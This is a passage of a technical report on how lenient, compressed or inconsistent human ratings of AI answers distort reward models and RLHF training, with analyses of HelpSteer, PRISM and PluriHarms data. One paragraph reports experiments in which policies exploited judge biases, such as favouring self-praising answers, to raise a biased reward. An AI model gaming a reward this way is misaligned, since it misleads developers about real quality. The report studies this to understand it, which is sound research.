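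### Paid annotators

The best-supported causes of rating inflation at work and in marketplaces should be weak or absent when annotators rate an AI's answers, because a low rating doesn't reduce anyone's bonus or lead to an awkward meeting. This is an inference from the differences between the settings, and it would be wrong if annotators felt sympathy for the model or wanted to please the company that built it.

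Annotators still have interests of their own, and these could push scores in either direction. If a project requires a written reason for every low score, or its reviewers question low scores more often than high ones, a low score takes more work and carries more risk, which amounts to a λ above 1. If reviewers instead look for mistakes that the annotator missed, overrating is the worse error for the annotator. If underrating is half as bad for the annotator as overrating, the annotator in the illustration would report 3.57 instead of 4.43.

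A third possibility is that the project drops annotators who disagree with the others too often. The safest score is then the one others are likely to give, so annotators who are unsure would tend to choose common scores. This would narrow the range of scores even if the average stayed accurate.

All three effects on annotators are conjecture. In the nearest workplace evidence, Jawahar and Williams cite two 1990s studies suggesting that making supervisors answer for their ratings may reduce leniency, but they add that there is little research on how to do this reliably with real managers. The result presumably also depends on whether the person asking for an explanation prefers high scores or accurate ones.

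Doubt about quality is the cause most likely to carry over to rating an AI's answers, because many of them are hard to check. It could also do more harm than a general rise in scores. Suppose an annotator's best estimate is 4.3 for a simple answer, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and 4.0 for a technical answer, with a standard deviation of 1.5. If underrating is twice as bad for the annotator as overrating, the annotator's best choice is to report about 4.52 for the simple answer and 4.65 for the technical one. The answer the annotator thinks is worse gets the higher score because its quality is less certain. This example applies Golman and Bhatia's formula and is not a finding about annotators.

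It is also unclear whether agreeable people would rate generously as annotators. The estate agents in Hong Kong were rating colleagues, and a wish not to hurt a colleague's feelings may not affect how someone scores a paragraph of text.

### Users who rate the system they are talking to

Unlike annotators, users rate an answer in the middle of a conversation with the system that wrote it, which might affect their ratings. People tend to give a more positive opinion of someone's work when that person asks them than when a third party does. In the 1990s, the communication researcher Clifford Nass and colleagues argued that people automatically treat computers the same way. Nass, Moon and Carney published the politeness experiments in 1999, following an earlier report in 1994.

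Heyselaar (2023) repeated the procedure and describes it in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*. "CASA" stands for "computers are social actors", the name of Nass's theory. A computer taught each participant 20 facts about American culture, gave a 12-question test, and then praised its own teaching. Participants rated the session on 21 adjectives, such as "helpful" and "fair". Some entered their ratings on the same computer and others on an identical one in another room.

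In the original study, with ten people in each group, the average rating was 5.6 out of 9 from people who answered on the same computer and 4.5 from people who answered on a different one. Heyselaar tested 132 people, and both groups averaged 5.7 (standardised difference −0.03). A study of this size would almost certainly have detected an effect as large as the original, but it could miss a standardised difference of 0.2.

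Heyselaar suggests that people may treat a technology socially only while it is new, and that they may still treat newer systems such as chatbots this way. She also notes that participants today might assume the two computers are connected, and so be equally polite to both. The experimental computer was deliberately impersonal, and never called itself "I" or used language that implied emotions. Chatbots usually do call themselves "I", so the null result can't rule out politeness towards them.

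Tests with other technology have given mixed results. Heyselaar lists studies in which people responded socially to voice navigation, a voice assistant or a robot, and others in which they didn't respond socially to a text chatbot or robots. People also seem to hold back less with machines than with each other. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) found that participants did more to manage the impression they made when they believed their interviewer was human. *One size fits all?* adapted a test of everyday considerateness and found that people did not treat robots as considerately as they treat humans.

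*Exploring Human-LLM Conversations* (2024) found that users often write "please" and "thanks" to chatbots, and that thanks typically come in the last message. But this measures politeness in wording, and someone can thank a chatbot and still give its answer a low score.

A more direct experiment suggests that courtesy can influence judgement. *Is It Good to Say "Thank You" to ChatGPT?* describes a chat interface that suggested replies for the user to send. When the suggested reply thanked the chatbot, users were more likely to report that it had followed their instructions and made an effort, even though they had already read its answer. They also became more willing to use chatbots frequently. Thanking the chatbot may have changed what users really thought of it, so the result doesn't show that they inflate their ratings to be polite.

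Thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which some developers use in training, are more like the labour market's private feedback than its public star ratings. Other users don't see them, and no worker loses income because of them. If the comparison holds, people should be fairly candid when they click, and a high share of thumbs-up would mainly reflect what they like, which may include pleasant answers that are wrong.

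## Do the ratings collected to train AI systems show the same distortions?

Ratings of AI answers look much like ratings of employees. Scores bunch at the top of some scales, some raters are consistently harsher than others, and an answer that does well on one criterion tends to do well on others. Few public datasets include an independent standard to check ratings against, so it is harder to say how much of this is error. The evidence also comes from a handful of datasets, most of which contain answers from older models.

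### Separating the rater from the answer

A low score can mean a poor answer, a demanding criterion or a strict rater. The many-facet Rasch model, which Linacre introduced in 1989 and which testing specialists use widely, tries to separate the three. It takes two neighbouring scores, such as 4 and 5, and predicts how much likelier the higher one is. In the version that Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, applied to AI-written text, the formula is

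log(P(score k) / P(score k − 1)) = θ − δ − ρ − τ

- θ is the quality of the answer.
- δ is the difficulty of the criterion, which is higher if good scores on it are hard to get.
- ρ is the severity of the rater, which is negative for a lenient one.
- τ is the threshold for the step from k − 1 to k, estimated separately for each rater.

If an answer has a quality of 1, and the difficulty and threshold are both 0, a rater with a severity of 0 is e¹, or about 2.7, times as likely to give it a 5 as a 4. Given that the score is a 4 or a 5, the chance that it is a 5 is 73%. That chance is 50% for a strict rater with a severity of 1 and 88% for a lenient rater with a severity of −1.

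The thresholds show how each rater uses the scale. A rater who keeps to the middle readily gives a 3 rather than a 1 but seldom a 7 rather than a 5, so the early thresholds are low and the late ones high. Widely spaced thresholds are therefore a sign of central tendency, which the model can distinguish from severity.

None of this works unless the raters' assignments overlap. If Ann scores the first hundred answers and Ben the second hundred, and Ben's average is a point lower, Ben may be stricter or the answers he scored may be worse. The model can estimate the difference in strictness only if the two score some of the same answers, or each share some with a third rater.

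Even with complete overlap, the model estimates raters' severity only relative to one another. If every rater became one unit more lenient and every answer one unit worse, θ − ρ would stay the same, and so would the predicted scores. A neutral pool judging good answers can therefore produce the same scores as a lenient pool judging mediocre ones. Analysts usually set the average severity to zero by convention, so "lenient" just means more lenient than the other raters. Inflation shared by the whole pool can't be detected without an outside standard, and an accurate rater in a lenient pool will look severe. If two of three raters add two points to every score and the third is accurate, the accurate one appears to be 1.33 points too strict.

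The standard model also assumes that all raters are equally consistent and that each rater's severity is the same for every answer. In *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026) consider both assumptions unrealistic. Supervisors' opinions of particular managers mattered more than the supervisors' general severity, but the standard model treats such opinions as noise. The extended model adds a term for them and also lets a score depend on the quality of whatever the rater judged just before. So far Mignemi and colleagues have applied it to smell tests and clinical assessments rather than to AI answers.

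### Ratings of AI-written summaries

In the most detailed study of individual raters in AI data, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish analysed 6,312 ratings from OpenAI's early research on training models to summarise text. Fifteen trained raters had scored summaries of 639 news articles from 1 to 7 on coverage, factual accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The summaries came from 19 systems, most of which were language models trained in various ways. The 19 also included human-written summaries and a baseline that copied an article's first three sentences.

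Most raters seldom used the lower end of the scale and often gave a 7, especially for accuracy and coherence. Raters 2, 6 and 8 were consistently more lenient than the others, and raters 4, 10 and 12 were mostly severe. Rater 10 also kept to the middle of the scale.

The three severe raters are also the three whom Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish single out for not bunching their scores at the top. They may have been too strict, or they may have read closely enough to find faults the others missed, in which case most of the pool was too lenient. The Rasch model can't show which is true, but experts could find out by checking a sample of the summaries.

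The researchers measured agreement by calculating weighted kappa on 371 summaries that at least two people had rated. This statistic is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance, and larger disagreements lower it more.

| Criterion | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 0.50 |
| Content coverage | 0.48 |
| Overall quality | 0.47 |
| Coherence | 0.31 |

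These values are low partly because the scores are bunched. Two raters gave exactly the same score for accuracy 68.5% of the time, yet the kappa was only 0.50. When nearly every score is a 7, chance alone produces a lot of agreement. Two people who each give a 7 to a random 90% of summaries, and a 6 to the rest, will agree 82% of the time and have a kappa of zero.

Unlike a correlation, kappa also falls when one rater scores consistently higher than another, so the two can be compared only roughly. Still, the kappa of 0.47 for overall quality is close to the correlation of 0.52 between two supervisors' ratings of the same employee's overall performance.

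Scores on the four criteria also rose and fell together. Their internal consistency, measured by a statistic called alpha, averaged 0.85, which for four criteria implies that pairs of them correlated at about 0.59 on average. A single underlying quality accounted for nearly all of the pattern. Halo would produce this pattern, but there are other possible reasons for it. One of the criteria was overall quality, which the instructions said could encompass the other three, and a garbled summary may well be inaccurate too. Workplace researchers detect halo by comparing scores across raters, but that would be difficult here because most of the summaries had only one rater.

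The adjustment for raters changed which systems ranked highest. In the raw averages, an 11-billion-parameter model called T5 did best among the trained models, followed by a model trained on human-written summaries of similar news articles and then a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback. After the adjustment, the 6.7-billion-parameter model and a much smaller one trained the same way took the top two places, ahead of T5 and the human-written summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that some systems had looked strong only because lenient raters scored them.

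There is good reason to doubt that the adjustment removes differences in severity between the groups of raters. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted a separate Rasch model for each system, after finding that they could not estimate a single model with the system as an extra term. Each fit therefore has its own zero point. Suppose two systems are equally good, but strict raters give the first an average of 5 and lenient raters give the second an average of 6. If each fit sets the average severity of its own raters to zero, both groups count as neutral and the second system still looks better. The researchers do not say what puts the 19 sets of estimates on one scale.

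How the raters divided the work also matters. Most of them reportedly scored all 19 summaries of each article they took on. A lenient rater who does that raises every system's average by about the same amount, which can't change the order. Coverage was evidently incomplete, since 6,312 ratings come to only about ten per article, so leniency could have affected the ranking somewhat. But part of the change had nothing to do with raters, because a simpler statistical model that leaves them out already moved the larger human-feedback model from third place to second. Statistical models of this kind don't treat every step on the rating scale as equal, so they can reorder systems whose raw averages are close.

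Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call the study a proof of concept. It gives good evidence that some raters in the pool were consistently harsher than others, but much weaker evidence about which system was best. OpenAI collected these ratings to evaluate the finished systems, after it had trained its reward model on comparisons between pairs of summaries, so the scores played no part in training.

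### Scores in Nvidia's datasets

Nvidia's HelpSteer datasets are closer to the training process, because their scores were collected to train reward models. *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) contains about 37,000 answers, each scored by one annotator from 0 to 4 on five attributes. For its successor, *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), at least three people scored each of 21,362 answers, most of which came from stronger models.

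| Attribute | HelpSteer average (standard deviation) | HelpSteer2 average (standard deviation) | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 2.79 (0.98) | 2.87 (1.27) | – | – |
| Correctness | 2.84 (0.99) | 2.96 (1.27) | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 3.30 (0.77) | 3.64 (0.65) | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 1.44 (0.82) | 1.70 (0.70) | 0.24 | 0.18 |
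| Verbosity | 1.53 (0.93) | 2.00 (0.76) | 0.26 | 0.06 |

The helpfulness scores in HelpSteer2 show little range restriction. Their standard deviation was 1.27, compared with the 1.41 expected if annotators had used all five scores equally often. The average of 2.87 is above the midpoint of 2, but that alone doesn't show leniency, for the same reason as in the workplace. Even so, Wang and colleagues report in later work on the same answers that about 27% of pairs were tied on helpfulness, though annotators who then compared the two answers often preferred one.

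Coherence scores, by contrast, are mostly 4s, the highest score possible. Their average of 3.64 requires at least 64% of them to be 4s, because every other score is 3 or lower. If all scores are whole numbers, the standard deviation narrows that share to between 69% and 73%. The same calculation for the first HelpSteer gives 39% to 49%, so more coherence scores reached the maximum as the models improved.

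Wang and colleagues attribute the rise in coherence scores to stronger models, which no longer have trouble writing coherently. That is easy to believe, so the rise needn't be leniency. But for most answers in HelpSteer2, the coherence score no longer distinguishes better from worse. A score that hardly varies also tends to have a low kappa and a weak correlation with other scores. This helps explain why the weighted kappa for coherence was only 0.43 even after heavy filtering, compared with 0.79 for helpfulness, and why the correlation between the two attributes fell.

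The correlation of 0.94 between correctness and helpfulness is higher than the 0.81 between different qualities when one person rated a manager. Some of the correlation comes from the definitions, because the guidelines describe helpfulness as an overall quality rating, and correctness covers completeness as well as truth. A wrong or incomplete answer isn't very helpful, so it would tend to get low ratings on both.

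However, a correlation of 0.94 is slightly too high for that to be the whole explanation. If we treat the kappa of 0.79 as the correlation between two annotators, the average of three annotators has a reliability of about 0.92. Two averages with that reliability could not correlate above 0.92 if their errors were independent, even if correctness and helpfulness were the same thing. So annotators who overrated an answer's correctness probably tended to overrate its helpfulness too. This could be a halo effect, or annotators who missed a factual mistake could have given a helpfulness score that would have been fair had the facts been right. The calculation is rough, and we can't use it to distinguish between these explanations.

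Halo doesn't seem to have affected every scale. Verbosity and complexity ratings were almost unrelated to helpfulness ratings, but there is less reason to expect halo on those two scales because neither has a good end and a bad end.

### What filtering removes

The published scores are also a poor guide to how the typical annotator rates, because Nvidia and its contractor, Scale AI, discarded about half of all the annotations. The first ratings of helpfulness had a weighted kappa of 0.47, the same as for the overall quality of OpenAI's summaries. It rose to 0.71 after the team clarified the guidelines, dropped annotators who often disagreed with others and kept only the three most similar ratings of each answer. It reached 0.79 after the team also removed answers whose remaining ratings differed by more than two points.

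Filtering of this kind removes unusually lenient or severe scores, but it can't detect leniency that most annotators share. Suppose five people score a fluent answer and four give it a 4. The fifth checks the sources, finds a serious mistake and gives it a 1. The rule keeps three of the 4s and discards the 1.

It is unclear how often this happens. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report in *HelpSteer3* that when the Nvidia team read some early feedback for a later dataset, outliers tended to be mistaken. In their example, which is much like the one above, one annotator called an answer slightly helpful and four called it perfectly helpful. They present this as an impression and don't say how many outliers they checked.

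The same team let annotators see two answers before finalising their feedback on either, partly to prevent "overly harsh feedback for minor issues". This suggests that leniency was not the main problem. Paid annotators, unlike managers, may have more reason to look for faults than to overlook them, though one design choice is weak evidence for this.

Groups of annotators can also differ in how they use a scale. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected more than 40,000 comparisons on a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). Annotators from Scale AI judged answers to general, science and coding questions, and their combined scores peaked near −2 and 2. Annotators from another company, Translated, judged answers to questions in languages other than English, and their combined scores peaked at 0. Wang and colleagues suggest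 that Scale AI may have trained its annotators to give stronger judgements, or that the multilingual questions were easier and produced answers of more similar quality.

Neither explanation fits all of the data. The coding questions came from the same collection of ChatGPT conversations as the multilingual ones, yet the verdicts on them had two peaks. Scale AI also supplied the annotators for the earlier comparisons in HelpSteer2, and those verdicts peaked at 0. Perhaps Scale AI changed how it trained annotators between the two projects, or answers to coding questions differ more in quality. To find out, Nvidia would have to give both groups of annotators the same questions.

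### Annotators who contradict themselves

Inconsistency is a different fault from leniency. An annotator who always gives a routine greeting 95 out of 100 may be lenient but is consistent. In PRISM, a public dataset in which about 1,500 people rated chatbots' answers on a scale up to 100, one person rated the same reply to "Hello" three times and gave it 10, 50 and 100. The average of 53 is neither generous nor strict, but the scores carry almost no information about the reply. Averaging many people's ratings reduces random inconsistency but doesn't remove leniency that the raters share.

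Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many such ratings don't reflect genuine preferences. They found 683 pairs in PRISM where the same person had rated nearly identical material, and in 136 of them (20%) the two scores were at least 15 points apart. But the answers were identical in only 65 of those 136 pairs. In the other 71, the person was scoring two different answers, so different scores may have been right.

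The strictest test required the same question, answer and model, which left 44 cases with an average gap of 35 points between ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that people probably had no real opinion to report in 25 of these cases. Most of the 25 were greetings, thanks and other small talk, and the rest were factual questions. One person gave 89 and then 15 to the same accurate answer about whether you can bury a geocache. These 44 cases show that such reversals happen, but they can't be used to estimate how common they are.

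A fixed threshold is hard to interpret because people differ in how much of the scale they use. A 15-point gap is small for someone whose ratings range from 5 to 100 but large for someone who stays between 70 and 90. In a larger and more loosely matched set of PRISM pairs, 54% differed by at least 15 points. When Ghafouri and colleagues measured each gap against the typical gap for that annotator, 46% exceeded one standard deviation and 21% exceeded two.

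Ghafouri and colleagues draw their main results from PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of requests to an AI, rather than its answers, from 0 to 100. A lenient rater here is one who gives low scores. They report that removing the more inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of requests and moved average ratings by about 13 points.

Both figures probably overstate the effect of removing people. The more consistent half of the pool rated requests 13.19 points more harmful, on average, than the less consistent half. If the halves contributed equally many ratings, dropping the less consistent half would move the overall average by half of that gap, or about 6.6 points.

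The 18.6% comes from a simulation that repeatedly drew five annotators for each request and took their majority verdict on whether it was harmful. Drawing only from the consistent half of annotators changed the verdict for 17 requests compared with drawing from everyone, and drawing only from the inconsistent half changed it for 11. The published percentage matches the sum of these counts divided by about 150 requests. If it was calculated that way, drawing only from the consistent half changed about 11% of the verdicts.

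Ghafouri and colleagues also found that less consistent annotators tended to be more lenient, with a correlation of −0.65 between an annotator's inconsistency and average harm rating. They conclude that inconsistency pushes harm ratings down rather than only adding noise. The way they measured inconsistency may explain part of this result. They used each person's ratings of different requests on one theme, such as privacy or self-harm, rather than repeated ratings of the same request. They divided the variance of those ratings by the variance they would expect from a random selection of that person's ratings, and counted a low ratio as consistent.

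This measure can make a harsh annotator look consistent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an annotator rates five requests on a dangerous theme at 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100, and five milder requests at 10 to 50. The ratio for the dangerous theme is about 0.27. A second annotator sees the same differences between requests but rates each one 30 points higher, up to the scale's maximum of 100. Four of the five dangerous requests then score 100, and the ratio drops to about 0.04. The second annotator looks about seven times as consistent only because the scale stops at 100.

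Some contradictory ratings come from a reaction many annotators share, rather than from careless individuals. Two wordings of the same request to defeat a reactor's safety systems received average harm ratings of 80 and 65. Because random errors would mostly cancel out across about 90 annotators, many of them must have found the first wording more alarming. Two harmless questions about executives at Goldman Sachs both averaged 6.2.

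Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent annotators would produce a better reward model. PluriHarms has no independent standard for how harmful a request is, so it can't show whether the consistent half of the annotators was more accurate or just stricter.

### How little of the data is public

Leading laboratories publish almost none of the judgements they train on. Meta disclosed using more than a million comparisons for Llama 2, and for Llama 3 it gave only a combined figure of 10 million examples for preference training and ordinary fine-tuning, as Wang and colleagues note. Readers cannot tell from these figures who the raters were, how they used the scale or how often they disagreed.

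The public datasets are much smaller. Anthropic's 2022 release has more than 160,000 comparisons, and HelpSteer3-Preference has about 40,000. Two other popular collections, UltraFeedback and Nectar, contain no human judgements because GPT-4 did the rating.

To compare raters' severity, a researcher needs to know who gave each score and needs raters who scored some of the same answers. Size isn't the main obstacle, since OpenAI's 15 raters were enough to reveal differences in severity. About 1,000 people worked on HelpSteer2, but any two of them rarely scored the same answers, which would make their severity hard to compare. To measure inconsistency, a researcher needs people to rate the same thing twice. Ghafouri and colleagues chose PRISM and PluriHarms because more widely used datasets lack the repeated or reworded items that their tests require.

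Detecting inflation across a whole pool of raters would also require independent expert scores. Today's models write better answers than those in the public datasets, so scores for other qualities may now be as close to the top of the scale as coherence scores were in HelpSteer2.

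## What do leniency and a narrow range of scores do to a reward model?

If every rater is lenient by the same amount, the reward model's scores are too high, but the best policy is the same as it would be with accurate scores. Leniency changes the policy only when raters are more lenient toward some answers to a prompt than others. A narrow range of scores weakens training, and a ceiling on scores hides the difference between good answers and the best ones. These conclusions come mostly from the mathematics of training, because hardly anyone has tested them with lenient raters.

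### What the reward model learns from scores

A simple model of a rating is

score = a × quality + b + noise

where the scale cuts off any result above its top or below its bottom. The slope a is the number of points by which the rater's score rises when quality rises by one point. The offset b is the amount the rater adds to every answer or takes away from it. In the earlier example all three raters had a slope of 1, and their offsets were −1 for the strict rater, 0 for the accurate one and +2 for the lenient one. A rater who gave the same four answers 4, 4, 5 and 5 would have a slope of 0.4 and an offset of 2.7.

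Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, fitted a line of this kind to the ratings of each of 1,394 participants in PRISM, using a reward model's output in place of true quality. The offsets had a standard deviation of about 11 points on the 100-point scale, and their variance was about a fifth of the variance that a single line for everyone left unexplained. Not all of the variation in offsets is leniency. Raj centred the reward model's outputs separately for each person, so a high offset may also mean that the person saw better answers.

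The prediction with the smallest squared error is the average score. With enough data, and away from the ends of the scale, a regression reward model therefore learns

reward = average slope × quality + average offset

where the averages cover the raters who tend to score answers like this one. If a project assigns raters at random, both averages are the same for every answer. Individual differences in leniency then act as noise. With offsets as varied as those in PRISM, two equally good answers scored by different people would differ by an amount with a standard deviation of about 15 points from the offsets alone. That is a lot of noise for a single pair, but it averages out over a large dataset.

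### Why shared leniency cancels

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, start from the standard formula for the policy that best balances reward against the penalty for leaving the starting point:

best policy's chance of an answer ∝ starting policy's chance × exp(reward / β)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". We get probabilities by dividing each answer's weight by the total weight of all possible answers to the prompt. Adding two points to every reward multiplies every weight by exp(2/β), and the division cancels this factor.

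The added amount can differ between prompts. If raters are generous about poems and harsh about tax advice, every poem for a given prompt gains the same bonus and every piece of tax advice loses the same amount. Two reward functions that differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt have the same best policy. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2023) restates this result from the paper that introduced direct preference optimization, a method of training on comparisons without a separate reward model.

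Real training doesn't reach the best policy, but many training algorithms subtract the expected reward for a prompt before updating the policy, which also removes a shared offset.

### When leniency depends on the answer

Suppose the strict rater gives a 5 to answer D, which has a quality of 6, and the lenient rater gives a 6 to answer B, which has a quality of 4. A reward model that learned these scores would rank B above D. If the starting policy is equally likely to write either answer and β is 1, training on true quality would raise D's chance from 50% to 88%, but training on these scores would lower it to 27%.

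The table applies the same formula to all four answers from the earlier example, which have qualities of 3, 4, 5 and 6. It assumes that the reward model reproduces the scores exactly and that β is 1.

| Scores used for training | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of C | Chance of D | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 4.50 |
| Accurate rater, or strict rater, scores everything | 3% | 9% | 24% | 64% | 5.49 |
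| Average of all three raters | 4% | 11% | 29% | 56% | 5.38 |
| Lenient rater scores everything | 5% | 15% | 40% | 40% | 5.14 |
| Slope of 0.5 for every answer | 10% | 17% | 28% | 46% | 5.08 |
| Lenient rater scores A and B, strict rater scores C and D | 20% | 53% | 7% | 20% | 4.27 |

Only the last row is worse than no training. The same two raters would have done much less damage if each had scored every answer.

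The reward model's input doesn't include who gave a score, so the model can pick up leniency only if it correlates with something in the text. The timing of the work can create such a correlation. Lambert describes typical contracts in which a vendor delivers data in weekly batches for about six weeks, with the first weeks used for calibration. Suppose raters start out strict and relax later, while the developer switches to a newer model that uses more headings. An answer of quality 4 without headings might get a 3 in the first batch, and an answer of the same quality with headings might get a 6 in the last. The reward model can fit this difference by adding three points for headings.

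This could happen even if no prompt appeared in both batches, because the reward model applies what it has learned about headings to every prompt. The offset would cancel if it applied equally to every answer to a prompt, but here the model attributes it to headings. For the same reason, having one rater score all the answers to a prompt only partly protects a regression reward model, which still learns from differences in scores between prompts. In a direct comparison of two answers, the rater's offset drops out. The bonus for headings matters as long as the policy writes answers both with and without them, and it cancels if the policy eventually uses them in every answer.

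Slow changes in the rater pool could have similar effects. In the online labour market described earlier, average ratings rose by more than a point in nine years. If annotators' scores drifted upwards like this, the reward model would favour whatever distinguishes recent answers from old ones. If annotators instead came to expect more as models improved, the reward model would favour the style of older answers.

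Differences in leniency between languages should do less harm. If German raters are stricter than French ones, the offset mostly depends on the language of the prompt, so it cancels when responses to the same prompt are compared. It could still affect a prompt that leaves the language open, because the policy would get a higher reward for answering in French.

A single annotator can also be more lenient with some answers than with others. If annotators inflate the scores of hard-to-check answers more, as in the earlier calculation, the vaguer or more technical of two answers to a prompt may gain an advantage.

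*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes the general problem by splitting the reward into a true part and a spurious part. The spurious part tilts the policy further, by an amount that depends on how it varies among equally acceptable answers. In a simple example, training lowers the rate of truly acceptable answers even though the reward seemed to predict acceptability well in the training data.

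Experiments with AI judges provide evidence of this effect. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes policies trained with judges that had known biases, such as favouring certain wording or answers that praise themselves. With these two biases, the biased reward kept rising while an unbiased version fell or levelled off. In two other settings the policy did not exploit the bias, perhaps because it rarely produced the favoured behaviour. That explanation would fit the formula, since a bonus has little effect if almost none of the policy's answers earn it.

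### Could raters' working conditions shift their labels?

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose another way labels might change over time. They suggest that annotators under sustained stress, for example from reading about abuse or self-harm, may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and validation. They present no data showing that this hypothesis is true. Most of the evidence on strain comes from content moderation, and little is known about strain among people who compare AI answers.

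Their calculation shows how a small shift could grow. Suppose 20% of judgements come from annotators under strain, who are 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer. If the two answers would otherwise be equally popular, the comforting one wins 53% of comparisons. A Bradley-Terry reward model fits this with a reward gap of 0.12, which multiplies the odds of the comforting answer by exp(0.12/β). The factor is only 1.13 when β is 1, but about 3.3 when β is 0.1.

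Adding more raters would not average out such a shift, and agreement checks could miss it if annotators work under the same conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk recommend checking whether labels change within a work session or when the rubric, model version or vendor policy changes. If labels stay stable once researchers control for topic, model version and rubric, the hypothesis becomes less plausible. The most direct test is to check whether annotators' preferences change as they see more distressing material, but this requires records of individual annotators that companies do not publish.

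### A narrow range acts like a stronger penalty

When every rater uses only part of the scale, the slope falls. Leaving out the offset, the best policy becomes

starting policy's chance × exp(a × quality / β)

Accurate scores would produce the same policy with a penalty of β/a, so a slope of 0.5 has the same effect as doubling the penalty. The policy still learns to prefer better answers, but it stays closer to the starting point. In the table, D's chance rises to 46% instead of 64%.

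A developer can undo this by halving β or rescaling the rewards, but noise is harder to fix. If the slope halves and raters are as inconsistent as before, the developer needs four times as many ratings to measure a difference in quality as precisely. Rescaling also enlarges any errors the reward model has learned.

Rescaling all rewards by one number won't help if the slope varies by topic. Suppose raters use the whole scale for poems but give almost all tax advice a 5 or 6, because they can't tell how good it is. If the slope is 1 for poems and 0.25 for tax advice, the effective penalty is four times as strong for tax advice. Training would then improve the poems but barely change the tax advice.

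A narrow range can also change how much each criterion counts. Coherence scores in HelpSteer2 varied about half as much as helpfulness scores. If a developer added the two without weighting them, coherence would count about half as much as helpfulness in separating typical answers.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that the training time needed for a given improvement has a lower limit that grows as the variance of the rewards shrinks. The limit is proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3. Halving the differences between rewards cuts the variance to a quarter and raises the limit by about 59%.

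They also trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters against several reward models, using another, high-quality reward model in place of human preferences. One of the reward models ranked every pair of answers correctly but gave nearly equal scores to the answers that the language model was likely to write. The language model improved more slowly with this one than with less accurate reward models, which ranked at most 66% of pairs of such answers correctly but spread their scores further apart.

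Razin and colleagues had first put all the reward models on the same scale, which would have undone any uniform compression of the scores. The slow reward model must therefore have compressed some differences more than others, as a ceiling on scores does. Accuracy still mattered in longer training, because policies trained with inaccurate reward models stopped improving sooner and sometimes got worse.

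### What a ceiling hides

A ceiling does more damage than a low slope because it removes some differences altogether. When C and D both get a 7, the best policy keeps them in the same proportion as the starting policy. Lowering β cannot change this, since a difference of zero divided by any positive β is still zero.

Lowering β can, however, enlarge the effect of anything else that separates the two answers. If the reward model has learned a bonus of 0.2 for length and C is longer, the bonus multiplies C's odds against D by 1.2 when β is 1 and by 7.4 when β is 0.1. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) offers some evidence that surface features do dominate in this way. The reward models in that study gave nearly equal rewards to the two answers in most training pairs, and their confidence in a group of pairs closely followed how well length alone predicted the preferred answer.

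The formula also shows that a ceiling on rewards limits what training can achieve. Suppose the top 70% of the starting policy's answers all receive the highest reward. Even with almost no penalty, training can only remove the bottom 30% and leave the rest in their original proportions. The average answer would then be at the 65th percentile of the starting policy's answers, whereas without the ceiling it could approach the 100th. About 70% of coherence scores in HelpSteer2 were at the maximum, so a reward model trained only on those scores might have a similar limit.

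Zhang and colleagues show why the top of the scale matters. They calculated how well a policy would do if the reward model ranked some answers correctly and others in reverse order. When the reward model reversed the best answers, the policy seemed to do well at first, but its win rate collapsed as it moved further from its starting point. When the reward model ranked only the best 10% correctly and misjudged the rest, the policy came close to the best possible result after a moderate amount of training. A ceiling on ratings affects the same part of the scale, but it should do less harm than reversing the best answers because it only ties them.

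Strict raters are useful. In the example, the average of all three raters' scores is 5.33 for C and 6 for D, so the reward model can still tell them apart. The gap is two thirds of a point instead of a full point, and it remains because the strict and accurate raters had room on the scale to score D higher than C. A developer who dropped the strict rater as an outlier would lose part of this information.

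### Are close comparisons worth keeping?

If raters can barely distinguish two answers, a single judgement of the pair is close to random. In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested whether including such pairs in the training data makes a reward model worse. They trained a reward model on Anthropic's public comparisons, used it to calculate the gap between the two answers' rewards in each pair, and then trained new reward models only on the pairs with the largest gaps.

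They first checked that the gap reflected how clear the choice was by having GPT-4 judge 512 pairs 12 times each. Its judgments matched the human label 83% of the time for the fifth of pairs with the largest gaps, but less than half the time for the fifth with the smallest.

The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained policy's answer to the one that people had chosen in the original data.

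| Policy | All pairs | Best random subset | Best subset with large gaps | Share kept for large gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% | 40% |
| Llama-2 7B | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% | 60% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% | 50% |

Removing the close pairs seems to help, but probably by less than the table shows. Lin and colleagues tried several subset sizes and reported the best result for each method. For Mistral, even a random subset beat the full dataset by 4.5 points, which suggests that differences of a few points can come from chance or from reporting only the best result. The gains of 6 to 9 points over the random subsets are a fairer comparison. When the researchers instead kept the pairs with the smallest gaps, the reward models' accuracy fell below 50%.

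Their theoretical argument is less convincing. They measure the error that comes from labelling each pair once, when repeated labels would have shown how often people prefer each answer. They conclude that larger gaps make this error smaller. For a single pair, their formula amounts to

error = (1 − p)² × gap²

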